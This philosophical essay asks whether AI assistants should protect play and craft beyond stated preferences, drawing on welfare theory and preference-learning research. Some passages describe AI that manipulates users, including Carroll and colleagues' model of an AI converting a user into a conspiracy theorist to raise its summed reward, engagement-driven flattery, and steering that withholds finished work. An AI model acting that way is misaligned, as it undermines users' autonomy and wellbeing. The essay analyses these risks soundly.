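# Should beneficial AI promote play and other non-instrumental goods beyond satisfying stated preferences?

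## The question and the terms it needs

AI assistants are general-purpose systems that answer requests and carry out tasks for their users. Their developers intend them to be beneficial, most obviously by giving people what they ask for. Philosophers who study welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it, have long doubted that it consists only of getting what one asks for. Some activities seem worth doing oneself, for their own sake, and a person can lose something when a helper takes them over, even if the help is good. Whether a beneficial assistant should protect or encourage such activities, beyond following instructions, is an open design question.

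When a woman asks an assistant to write a song for a friend's wedding, her request is consistent with at least three desires. She may want a song. She may want to have written one herself, in which case getting a competent song in two seconds makes it less likely that she ever will. Or she may want to spend a few evenings writing, whether or not the result is any good.

By contrast, a person who asks an assistant to fill in an expense report wants her money back. She would lose nothing if the form were already filled in, so an assistant that does the whole job has done the right thing.

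Whether an activity is valued for its own sake or only for its result depends on the person doing it. A wedding singer who needs a dozen new songs by Friday may just want them done, as other people want their expenses done, while some bookkeepers love keeping a clean ledger. A one-line request rarely shows how the person sees the activity.

There is some evidence that people distinguish between wanting a thing done and wanting to do it themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks they might hand to an AI, from recipe searches to emotional support. Each respondent judged nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. They also rated how worried they would be that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully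 perform the activity. The more worried they were, the less they wanted to hand over, even after the researchers adjusted for trust in the AI, privacy concern, expected savings and other factors. This is a correlation across mostly imagined scenarios, and the analysis did not test whether the worry matters more in creative work than in, say, personal finance.

### Welfare, and goods that are more than means

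Philosophers mostly call welfare "well-being", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, they mean what is ultimately good *for* a person, as opposed to good in some other way. In the entry's example, giving money to a development charity may be morally good, and its effects may be good for other people, but whether it is good for the giver is a further question. Even if it is, being good for the giver is a different property from being morally good.

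The wedding song also raises questions that are separate from the woman's welfare. If she lets the guests believe that she wrote the assistant's song, she may wrong her friend, but this affects her welfare only if it makes her own life worse. The assistant's verses may also scan better than any she would have written, but a better song does not by itself make her better off.

Welfare can also be judged at a moment or over a whole life, and the two judgments can differ. Someone may have a bad evening trying and failing to find a rhyme, yet have a better life overall because of it.

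The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that ethics needs the notion of welfare. Someone who likes a singer's records will say that she listens because she enjoys them, and it would be odd for her to add that enjoyment contributes to her well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this sounds odd only because everyone already knows it, and that people do use the notion when goods compete, such as when someone is offered a well-paid job far from friends and family. That reply seems right, and people who use an AI assistant often face similar choices on a smaller scale. A user choosing between a free evening and a song of her own, both worth having, needs at least a rough idea of what each would add to her life.

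A non-instrumental good is good for a person in itself, not only for what it leads to. The expense money, by contrast, is valuable only for what it buys. Many things are good in both ways. Writing the song produces a song and pleases the friend, and it may also be good for the writer in itself. A rough test is to imagine the same results without the activity and ask whether the person has lost anything.

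The test can mislead, because doing something oneself may also matter for instrumental reasons. A student who has an assistant write her essay loses practice, but practice is valuable mostly for the skill it builds, so much of the loss would disappear if she could get the skill from a pill. If the assistant wrote a song for her instead, the pill would not make up for missing the chance to write it herself.

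Prayer is a purer example. *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer* (2026) reports how participants responded to AI tools for spiritual life. One tool, Daily Thankful, took over some of the user's reflection on the day, and participants felt that this made reflecting less valuable. It is hard to say what they could have gained from a version that worked perfectly, since even a well-phrased reflection by someone else would not have been their own.

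Play, craft and self-directed effort are likely candidates for goods of this active kind. Play is activity that people do mainly for its own sake, with or without rules. Craft is skilled activity that a person cares about doing well. Self-directed effort is work that a person does themselves, toward a goal and by means they have chosen. Writing the wedding song could be any or all of these.

### What the woman wants

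The assistant can't leave all this aside and simply go by what she wants, because "what she wants" has several meanings, which can lead to different answers.

A stated preference is what a person says they want, such as a request typed to an assistant or a rating given to its answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry treats preferences as comparative, meaning that a person prefers one thing to another. The woman asked for a song, but she did not say that she would rather have a song than help with writing one, and she may never have compared the two. In some such cases, a little reflection would reveal a preference the person already had. In others, the person could come to prefer either option, and nothing about them settles in advance which it will be. Some psychologists go further and hold that people construct their preferences when asked, so that the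 wording and the setting shape the reply. If so, an assistant that asks "shall I write this, or help you write it?" is partly creating the preference it asks about. But handing over a finished song also shapes what she wants, so this is a poor reason for not asking.

A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest they want. In the simplest formal version, someone reveals that she considers X at least as good as Y if she chooses X from a set of options that also contains Y. The requirement that Y be available matters a great deal for assistants. If an assistant offers someone only a finished song and she takes it, an observer can infer how she ranks that song against no song, but not how she ranks it against an unfinished song and an invitation to complete it, because she never had that option. Her choice also depends on her beliefs, and she may take the song because she wrongly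 thinks she could never write one. The other options available can also change what she chooses. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but would have taken it if there had been an orange there too.

People's choices can differ from what they say they value, and systems that learn from those choices may reproduce the difference. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with people's aspirations, concludes that this happens when an AI is trained on engagement, the signal that many online platforms optimise for. People consistently report valuing autonomy, competence and close relationships, yet heavy or passive social-media use is associated with lower well-being, although the size of the effect and its causes remain in dispute. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, give examples closer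 to AI assistants, as illustrations rather than measurements: a user may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

An informed preference is what a person would want if they knew the relevant facts and had thought clearly. One well-known version, from the philosopher Richard Arneson, also requires a calm mood and no errors of reasoning. Informed preferences look like the right thing for an assistant to aim at, but it is hard to find out what a given person's are. With full information, the woman would know how her own song would turn out, how the evenings of writing would feel, and what her friend would make of it. Neither she nor the assistant knows any of this. If the assistant guesses what she would really want and acts on that guess against what she has said, it risks paternalism, which means interfering with or managing a person's choices, without their consent,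 for their own good.

She may want the song almost entirely for her friend's sake. Such a preference can be strong, sincere and well informed, yet reveal little about her own welfare.

How much weight any of these preferences should carry depends on what welfare is, and philosophers usually sort the answers into three. On the preference account, welfare is the satisfaction of one's preferences. On hedonism, it is pleasure and the absence of pain. On an objective-list account, several things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Laukkonen and colleagues count a fourth, perfectionism, which identifies the good life with virtue and the excellent exercise of human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead treats Aristotle's theory, the best-known perfectionist view, as a version of the objective list. On all of these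 accounts, writing the song oneself can have some value. The accounts differ on whether a woman who neither wants to write it nor would enjoy writing it is missing anything.

### Four things "promote" could mean

Two people who disagree about whether an assistant should promote play or craft may be picturing quite different behaviour, because "promote" could mean at least four things.

1. Not displacing a good. The assistant avoids taking over an activity that the person would otherwise have done and valued. It does not hand a finished song to someone who meant to write one.
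2. Leaving room for it. The assistant helps in a way that keeps the activity open to her. It might draft a chorus and stop there, or ask which parts she would like to write.
3. Suggesting it. The assistant raises an option she had not mentioned, such as building the verses from her own memories of the friend, and then does whatever she decides.
4. Steering people toward it. The assistant acts so as to make it likelier that she writes the song, for instance by giving only hints, by praising her attempts more than they deserve, or by making the finished version harder to get.

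The right answer may differ for each. Hardly anyone would object in principle to an assistant that avoids displacing what people value, but this is hard to do in practice. An assistant that refused to write songs to avoid displacing songwriting would in effect steer everyone who asked, and it would let down the woman who only wanted a song. Leaving room would hardly inconvenience her, but it would be absurd with the expense report, because nobody wants to be asked which parts they would enjoy filling in themselves.

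People may want AI help that leaves them room to take part in a task more than the speed of a finished answer would suggest. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents who wanted at least some AI involvement in a task how they would like the AI to perform it. In about 66% of the answers, respondents wanted guidance, suggestions or work alongside them, and in 48% they wanted the AI to carry out the task or produce the result. Many wanted both, so the figures do not describe two separate groups, and they cover travel bookings as well as creative work.

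Suggestions are probably often harmless, but they can feel like judgments. Another tool in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Question for Your Prayer, gave users prompts, and participants felt that the AI was imposing moral judgments through them. They found this unsettling, and it threatened the serenity they were looking for. Suggesting to the woman that she might like to write the song herself could go wrong in a similar way if she took it to mean that asking for help was lazy.

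Steering will meet the most resistance, though much depends on who chose the goal. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users consent to, when they authorise a system to bring their immediate actions into line with their higher goals, from guidance where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Someone learning to write songs who tells her assistant to give her hints and never a whole verse has asked for steering, but a company that built in the same behaviour for everybody without asking would need to justify it.

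### Why defaults matter

Assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT take requests in ordinary language and respond with text, code or images. Newer ones also carry out multi-step tasks for the user, such as booking a trip. Wheeler and colleagues described an AI agent to their respondents as a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and take actions "to achieve user-defined goals". Users often define the goal in a single line, and the system has to fill in the rest. How it does so depends largely on training, in which developers reward the kinds of answer that people rate highly. The result is a default, which is what the assistant does when the user has not specified anything else.

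An AI assistant's default matters much more than one human helper's because it affects far more people. OpenAI alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Non-work messages made up more than 70% of ChatGPT conversations in an analysis by Chatterji and colleagues, cited by Wheeler and colleagues. If, for illustration, one in a thousand of OpenAI's users made a request like the wedding song in a given week, the default would determine the response in 1.2 million such cases. In most of them, probably nobody would have asked whether the person wanted a song or wanted to write one.

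The first question is whether assistants, as developers now build them, neglect play, craft and self-directed effort. The second is what developers and users could do about it without paternalism.

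## Welfare as getting what one wants

Whether an assistant neglects anything good for people depends on what is good for them. The preference account, which is closest to how developers already build assistants, holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. People can have preferences about much more than results, including play and craft. The account seems to leave little room for these, because a finished song in two seconds is exactly what the woman with the wedding asked for, but much of that impression comes from how economists and developers measure preferences.

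### Actual wants, informed wants and an ideal adviser

The simplest version counts every desire a person actually has. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes it as the view that what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil all of his desires throughout his life. A desire is fulfilled when what the person wants happens, whether or not the person feels anything as a result. If the woman wants her song to make the bride cry, and the bride cries after the woman has left the room, she has got what she wanted even if she never hears about it.

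But people often want things because of a mistake. In *Moral Realism* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton imagines Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, while clear fluids, which he finds distasteful, would soon make him better.

Most defenders of the account therefore count informed preferences. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in applying the idea to whole lives. On this view, a person's real good depends on the life plan he would choose with full information and sound reasoning, after vividly imagining what carrying out each plan would be like. Nobody is in this position, so Rawls allows that a sensible person will settle for a satisfactory plan once further thought is no longer worth the effort.

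Railton instead asks what A+, an idealized version of an actual person, A, would want A to seek if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. A+ is the same person as A, but with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no defects in his reasoning about means. What A+ wants for A can differ from what he wants for himself. For example, A+ has no use for more information, since he already has all of it, but he may well want A to find some.

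The difference matters for activities like songwriting. Much of the interest of writing a song is in discovering how it will turn out, and a fully informed version of the woman would already know. She might have no wish to write the song herself but still want her actual self to spend a few evenings on it. If defenders of the account considered only what the informed woman would want for herself, they would miss much of the value of learning, exploring and making things.

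### Why economists and AI developers favour it

The preference account is attractive partly because it defers to the person, so nobody else has to decide what her life should contain. Noggle (1999) points out in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that it also explains why a person's welfare matters to her, because getting what we want matters to us. This is harder to explain on the view that knowledge is good for someone whether or not she cares about it.

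The other attraction is that people give evidence of what they prefer. According to Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026), economists use preference satisfaction as a stand-in for welfare when they evaluate policies and markets. Preferences are also mathematically convenient. If a person's preferences obey certain axioms of consistency, a utility function can represent them by giving each option a number, and the person chooses as if she were maximizing the expected number.

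AI researchers have taken over much of this. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces developers' use of preferences in place of values to the economic theory of revealed preference. Since real people are inconsistent, researchers usually add some room for error. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the most common formula:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

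Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, and E[U(c)] is the utility she can expect from it. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and as it grows, she gets closer to always choosing the best option. Researchers observe what people choose and use the formula to infer the utilities that would best explain those choices. Developers can then use the inferred utilities as a training signal.

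An economist can use preferences as evidence of welfare without holding any particular view of what welfare is. She might be a hedonist who thinks people are fairly good at choosing what they will enjoy. The preference account makes the stronger claim that welfare consists in getting what one prefers. On such theories, as Sobel explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, the right kind of desire makes it true that something is good for someone and doesn't merely track that truth. So a finding that ratings or clicks are poor evidence of what people want is no objection to the preference account. If anything, the finding would trouble only those who think people's real preferences matter.

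### The stranger, the addict and the grass-counter

The standard objections describe people who get what they want without seeming any better off. Parfit meets a stranger who has what doctors believe is a fatal disease, and he strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again. The stranger does recover, and Parfit never finds out. If every desire counts, this recovery has made Parfit's life go better, which he thinks is implausible. (The stranger is on a train in an earlier chapter of the same book, and the case usually goes by that name.)

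Parfit repairs the theory by counting only desires about one's own life, and he calls this version the Success Theory. To test which desires count, he imagines an exiled parent who can get no news of his children. If the parent merely wants his children's lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, the Success Theory implies that his own life is no worse. But if he worked hard to give them a good start, and their lives later go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, the theory implies that his life is worse, even though he will never know, because he failed at something he wanted to do.

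Heathwood objects to this repair in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*. A sports fan's desire for her team to win isn't about her own life, he argues, yet the win seems to be a good thing in it. He reports that philosophers still haven't agreed on a solution to the problem of such remote desires.

Under the Success Theory, if the woman wants a good wedding song purely for her friend's sake, the quality of the assistant's song is rather like the stranger's recovery. But her wish to write the song herself is plainly about her own life, like the parent's wish to have raised his children well. A finished song might therefore satisfy the part of her preference that matters least to how well her own life goes. This conclusion is tentative, because the song's success might matter to her as a victory matters to Heathwood's sports fan.

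Adding up desires creates a different problem. Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug. Every morning you wake with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he makes sure you always have one. The doses are neither pleasant nor painful, and otherwise your life goes on as before. If welfare were the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the addiction would make you much better off. Parfit thinks this is clearly wrong, and concludes that only global preferences should count, meaning preferences about one's life as a whole or about some part of it considered as a whole. On this view, the addiction makes you worse off because you would prefer not to be an addict.

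He adds that in countless similar real cases, one life would fulfil more of a person's passing desires, but she would prefer another life overall. Heavy use of an AI assistant could easily be one of these cases. On each occasion, a person may prefer to have the assistant write the song, toast or birthday poem for her. But if she thought about ten years of such occasions together, she might prefer to have written some of the pieces herself. An assistant that handles one request at a time learns mostly about local preferences, and no single request would show the problem.

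The most famous objection concerns a man who counts grass. In Rawls's version, he is intelligent and earns a living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but his only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. Rawls says we would first look for another explanation. For example, the man might be neurotic and count grass to avoid other people. But if this is his nature and it can't feasibly be changed, Rawls accepts that counting grass is good for him. Parfit makes the case harder by supposing that the man knows he could achieve great and useful results in applied mathematics and still prefers counting grass. He also imagines someone whose fully informed preference is to cause other people as much pain as possible without being caught.

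Parfit argues that a defender of the theory can't simply reply that nobody is really like this, because anyone who admits that such a person could want what is bad for him has already given up the theory. Railton gives a better answer, which is that we can criticise cruel desires as morally bad, and some others as poor taste, without insisting that satisfying them could never be good for anyone. Some people may be built so that they need "not-very-appetizing things" to flourish. This seems right about the grass-counter, who harms nobody and has found something he loves. It is harder to accept about the sadist, but an assistant can refuse to help him for his victims' sake, even if hurting them would be good for him.

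The grass-counter, an example critics use to make the preference account look absurd, also shows that the account doesn't reduce welfare to getting results. For him, all of the value lies in counting the blades himself. He has no use for the total, and a drone that counted them for him would spoil his afternoon.

According to what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle, people enjoy using their developed abilities, other things being equal, and they enjoy it more as their skill grows or the activity becomes more complex. His examples include chess, children's play, and pastimes that people elaborate almost endlessly. People still keep tasks like lacing their shoes simple, because time and energy are limited. If Rawls is right, most people's informed preferences will include some kind of skilled activity, and we can explain why craft matters without putting it on a list of objective goods.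 But the principle is a psychological claim, and Rawls describes it as a tendency that fear, risk or the strain of learning can outweigh.

### Wants that adapt, and wants that an AI changes

Someone who has never had the time or money for music may not want to make any. The philosopher Jon Elster compared such people to the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who have long been poor or oppressed, and who may learn to want very little as a result. If welfare is getting what one wants, these people may seem to be doing well, which is hard to believe.

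Better information doesn't always correct preferences shaped by limited options. A person could know everything about music and still not want to make any, because she has built her wants around a life without it. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings need not be any more informed or rational than the ones they replaced. A defender of this theory of welfare can count only what the person would have wanted if she had grown up with more options. But somebody then has to choose those options, which is hard to do without relying on a view about which lives are good. Some adaptation is also sensible, as when a man who can't sing gives up wanting to perform opera and takes up gardening.

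People can adapt to an AI assistant, as they do to other circumstances. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Standard methods represent a person's preferences with one fixed reward function, which scores what the AI does. Carroll and colleagues let the function change over time, partly in response to the AI's actions, and asked which version of the person the AI should try to satisfy.

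In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later exposure at +100. If the AI adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third, so its best strategy over three or more steps is to convert him.

Sticking to the preferences that people start with also causes problems. If Bob already believes in conspiracies when the AI first learns his preferences, the AI will try to keep him believing in them. Derek, a character Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even though it won't make him happy. If his assistant pushes him into it, he will come to hate the life and score it at −10 at every step from then on. An assistant that stuck to his original ambition would keep him writing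 poems anyway. His case suggests that an assistant should not always hold people to their creative ambitions.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. Every one of them either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was so cautious that the AI could hardly do anything. The most cautious approach allows a policy only if it does at least as well as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have:

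EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here π is the AI's policy, π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, θ is a possible state of the person with its associated preferences, and EU_θ is the expected utility by those preferences. The test would permit influence that Bob would welcome whichever preferences he ended up with, but in his case only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other in acceptable ways without having solved this problem.

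Heathwood describes a human version. An eccentric billionaire offers to move you to a city that doesn't appeal to you, with friends you don't want and a career that doesn't interest you, and to give you a pill that will gradually make you want all of it. The offer is dreadful by your present preferences, but by the preferences you would have there, you would be better off than you are now, since your present life includes some disappointments. Defenders of the preference account have to say which preferences count, and both answers have awkward consequences.

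*Constructive Alignment* (2026) applies this worry to ordinary conversation with an AI. It argues that if we test an AI only by whether it satisfies the preferences people express, we can't distinguish a system that respects their agency from one that succeeds by changing what they want. A defender can answer that people also have preferences about how their preferences change. Bob, for example, initially prefers not to become a conspiracy theorist, and that preference counts too. This answer helps a good deal when a person would judge the change the same way before and after it, but it doesn't help with Bob, who, once converted, would want the AI to convert him again.

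### Rosati's objection to ideal advisers

Railton's account relies on the judgment of a fully informed self. The philosopher Connie Rosati (1995) doubted both that such a self could exist and that we should care what it thinks. Norlin (1995) sets out the two arguments in a review of her article.

The first is that what is good for someone must connect with what she cares about. To understand all of a person's options, her adviser may need emotional capacities that she lacks. For example, a woman may freely point out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to feel how much this hurts them, and so may want her to stop. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what the adviser wants, much as an imaginary chocolate-lover's wish gives someone who hates chocolate no reason to order it.

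Rosati also argues that the adviser may be impossible. Two very different lives would give a person different sensibilities, so they can't be compared the way two flavours of ice cream can. Appreciating a life of close attention to other people takes a different sort of person from appreciating a life of cheerful obtuseness. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer either.

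Norlin thinks this shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to difficult problems, not that the adviser is impossible. He adds that the arguments apply to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options, but not to an account that requires only what she is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that the account ties a person to her current motives even when they conflict with her ideals. Beaulieu (1997) proposes counting her ideals among her motives, so that the adviser can consider a woman's wish to be someone who writes even if she never does.

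Railton's text suggests a further reply. On his view, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about him, such as his dehydration, his tastes and his ability to acquire new ones. The adviser's wishes only indicate what those facts support. Railton hopes that a good enough theory of how desires change with beliefs could make the imaginary adviser unnecessary, although he admits nobody has such a theory.

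Still, the more the adviser differs from the actual person, the less clear it is why she should listen. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that an idealised self is unlikely to provide a uniquely authoritative standard, and that people have to create themselves to some extent. This fits creative pursuits well, since someone deciding whether to take up songwriting is partly deciding what to become. The modest version is also the only practical one for an assistant, which can tell the woman that writing a passable verse takes about an evening and see whether that changes what she wants. The economist Robert Sugden objects even to correcting people's preferences, though mainly because he objects to paternalism.

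### Preferences about how the song comes about

Suppose the assistant's song would have a quality of 9 and the woman's own a quality of 6, but writing it herself is worth another 5 to her.

| | Quality of the song | Worth of writing it | Total for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant writes it | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| She writes it | 6 | 5 | 11 |

Someone who scores only results ranks the assistant's song above the woman's own, 9 to 6, while she ranks writing her own higher, 11 to 9. Both count preferences, but the scorer leaves out her preference about how the song is made.

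The preference account has room for play because it doesn't restrict preferences to results. People want to win chess games without cheating, and to climb mountains that have a cable car to the top. But the account doesn't imply that people should always do things themselves. Doing an expense report oneself, for example, is probably worth nothing. The woman does better by writing her own song if writing it is worth more to her than the loss in quality, which here is 3. If writing were worth only 2, the totals would be 9 for the assistant's song and 8 for hers, so she should take the assistant's.

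One reason someone might leave the 5 out is mathematical. Standard reward functions score a situation one step at a time and add up the scores. If the description of the wedding day says only that there is a song of quality 9, the function can't take into account who wrote it. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that such functions can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the desire to keep a promise, unless the description of each step includes the relevant history. Utility functions that score whole sequences of events can express these preferences.

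Researchers could handle the song case by recording who wrote the song, but it is hard to know in general which parts of the history to record. If a utility function can score any sequence in any way, it can explain any behaviour. Someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges may prefer apples, or she may value buying exactly that sequence above everything else. Researchers need a way to rule out silly explanations like the second, and scoring only results is a simple one.

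Leaving out the worth of writing changes what the formula for fallible choice predicts. With β set to 1 and only the quality scores included, the formula predicts that the woman will choose to write her own song about 5% of the time. Adding the worth of writing raises the prediction to 88%. A researcher who used the first version and saw her happily writing song after song would have to treat her love of writing as an error in choosing, or conclude that her songs were much better than they sound.

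The example assumes that the song's quality and the value of writing it herself can be measured on a single scale, which may be false. If we score them separately, the assistant's song gets (9, 0) and hers gets (6, 5), so neither is better in both respects. She may be unable to say which she prefers, yet not regard them as equal. We would then learn little from her choice. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) makes this point about someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona when neither is better overall. The choice doesn't reveal a preference, because the person didn't have one.

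The value of 5 that she places on writing might also change. If years of ready-made songs reduced it to 2, she would prefer the assistant's song by 9 to 8. The results-only scorer would then be right about what she prefers, partly because the assistant had changed her preferences. Whether this counts as a loss depends on which of her preferences matters, and that question is unsolved.

If she places no value on writing the song herself, even when she is fully informed and nobody has weakened her desire to write, the preference account implies that she loses nothing by taking the assistant's song. Many defenders of the account will think this is right. But anyone who believes she is still missing something good needs a different account of welfare.

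### Are preferences basic?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than measurement. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach to AI alignment (making AI systems act according to human values). The approach combines four ideas: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences, and that aligning it with many people means satisfying their preferences in aggregate.

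Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly object that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from reasons and values, such as beauty, honesty or health. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reason. They propose modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the results against each other where she can, and then decides. The woman might judge the two songs by how well they scan, how personal they are, and whether they are hers.

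Knowing the reasons behind a person's preferences helps an assistant predict what she will want in new situations better than a bare ranking does. If it learns only that a user preferred to write a wedding song herself, it can't tell whether she would also like to write the toast, the invitation, or the email to the caterer. If it learns that she wanted her friend to have something she had made, it can make a decent guess about all three.

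Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that the ratings developers collect are preferences in the relevant sense. Raters typically judge whether an answer is good of its kind, for instance whether it follows the instructions, and this is weak evidence of what would be good for the user overall. They would align general-purpose assistants with the ideal of a good assistant instead of with preferences. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person values, leaves hard choices to her, and recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate request.

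They do accept that a simple reward score can be adequate for narrow tasks where people know how to trade one consideration against another, and give the examples of buying groceries, planning travel and solving maths homework. Homework is a strange choice because, for a student who wants to learn the subject, who solves the problems matters much more than the trade-off they mention between correctness and verbosity. Even critics of preference-based methods can easily overlook this.

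A defender of the preference account can reply that much of the critique concerns how researchers represent preferences, and that the richer tools Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, such as scores with several dimensions, still represent preferences. An ideal of good assistance doesn't avoid hard choices either, because, as *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues, the norms attached to a role can be just as difficult to compare with each other as a person's own values. The paper also predicts that preference data will remain important because there is so much of it. *Position* objects that even coherent preferences can seriously damage society. That is a good reason not to satisfy all of them, but it doesn't show that satisfying them is bad for the people who have them.

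The claim that people construct preferences from reasons is harder to answer. The defender can say that writing is good for the woman because she prefers it, whatever her reasons. But this seems to reverse her own view, since she would probably say that she wants to write the song because it would be worth doing. Parfit describes the same disagreement about deception. On the Success Theory, being deceived is bad for people because they don't want to be, while on an objective-list theory, people don't want to be deceived because it is bad for them.

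An assistant can often help without settling this, because on either view it has to learn what each user prefers, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept.

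## Welfare as pleasure

According to hedonism, anything other than pleasure, including getting what one wants, is good for a person only if it brings her more pleasure or less pain. Play is therefore good to the extent that people enjoy it. A woman who lets an assistant write her wedding song loses any enjoyment she would have got from writing it, but she is better off if she spends the time on something she enjoys more. An evening of songwriting can be good for her even if she never wanted to spend it that way, and a miserable one is bad for her unless it leads to something better.

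Hedonists use the word "pleasure" broadly, to include the enjoyment of solving a problem or helping a friend as well as that of food or sex. They disagree about what pleasure is and whether some kinds are worth more than others.

### Bentham, Mill and Feldman

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded utilitarianism, treated pleasure as a feeling that comes in amounts. He valued a pleasure for one person by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness, and by whether further pleasures or pains were likely to follow. Its source made no difference, so push-pin, a children's game, was as valuable as poetry if it gave people as much pleasure. On this view, play doesn't have to be educational or improving to count, and an evening of funny videos counts just as much if it gives as much pleasure.

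John Stuart Mill thought that pleasures also differ in quality. He proposed asking people who know two pleasures well which they prefer. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other, it is the higher pleasure. Mill expected the pleasures of intellect and imagination to rank higher, so on his view an hour of songwriting could do the woman more good than an evening of mild amusement. Robert Nozick, in *The Experience Machine* (1974 and 1989), doubts that anyone has formulated the distinction adequately, and asks whether enough of a lower pleasure could outweigh a higher one. Mill's test also has trouble separating pleasure from other things people care about. If experienced songwriters prefer writing because they think it is worth doing, and not because they enjoy it more, their preference doesn't show that writing is the higher pleasure.

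The philosopher Fred Feldman distinguishes sensory pleasure, such as the warmth of a bath, from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something, such as a friend's engagement. He thinks the attitude is basic, so the warmth of the bath is a pleasure only because the bather is pleased to feel it, and the value of the experience depends on how pleased she is. This view seems to fit play well, since chess players don't enjoy the game because of any particular sensation, and a climber may be having a wonderful time even though her fingers are cold and aching.

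A review of Feldman's *Pleasure and the Good Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews borrows an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which someone out riding is pleased that she is riding but doesn't enjoy the ride. Feldman's account seems to treat these as the same thing. The difference matters for play because a man who takes up squash for his heart may be delighted throughout the match that he is exercising, yet enjoy none of it. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, suggests that Feldman could still treat pleasure as an attitude but require that attitude to have a feel.

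Feldman also sets out versions of hedonism that adjust the value of a pleasure to suit its object, for instance by counting it for less when the person is pleased about something false. If an assistant overpraised the woman's verses, her delight at having written a masterpiece would be worth less than equal delight at a song that really was good. The reviewer worries that such adjustments abandon hedonism's guiding idea that only more pleasure or less pain makes a life better. This worry seems justified, since the value of a pleasure now depends partly on whether the person is pleased about something true. A hedonist who wants to keep the view simple has to say that pleasure in something false is as good as equal pleasure in something true.

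### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine tests the claim that welfare is pleasure. He asks readers to imagine a machine that can give them any experience they like. They float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, and it seems to them that they are writing a great novel or making a friend. They choose their experiences in advance from a large library, and in the 1974 version they come out every two years to choose more. Inside, they believe that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. In 1989, Nozick asked instead whether to plug in for the rest of one's life, and added an optional random device to allow for surprises.

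If a life is only as good as it feels from the inside, a well-programmed life in Nozick's experience machine should be better than almost any real one. Nozick expects most people to refuse it anyway, for three reasons. We want to do things, not just experience doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has spent years in a tank is neither brave nor cowardly. We also want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He concludes that something matters to us besides our experiences.

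In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick argues that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. His objection to the experience machine therefore goes beyond the claim that it fails to give us what we want, which a defender of the preference account could accept.

Most people's refusal to plug into the experience machine doesn't prove that reality is good for them, any more than the popularity of wealth proves that wealth is good in itself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* entry therefore presents the most convincing version of the argument as an inference to the best explanation, on which reality matters to most people because it is valuable in itself. A hedonist can respond by finding a better explanation for the refusals.

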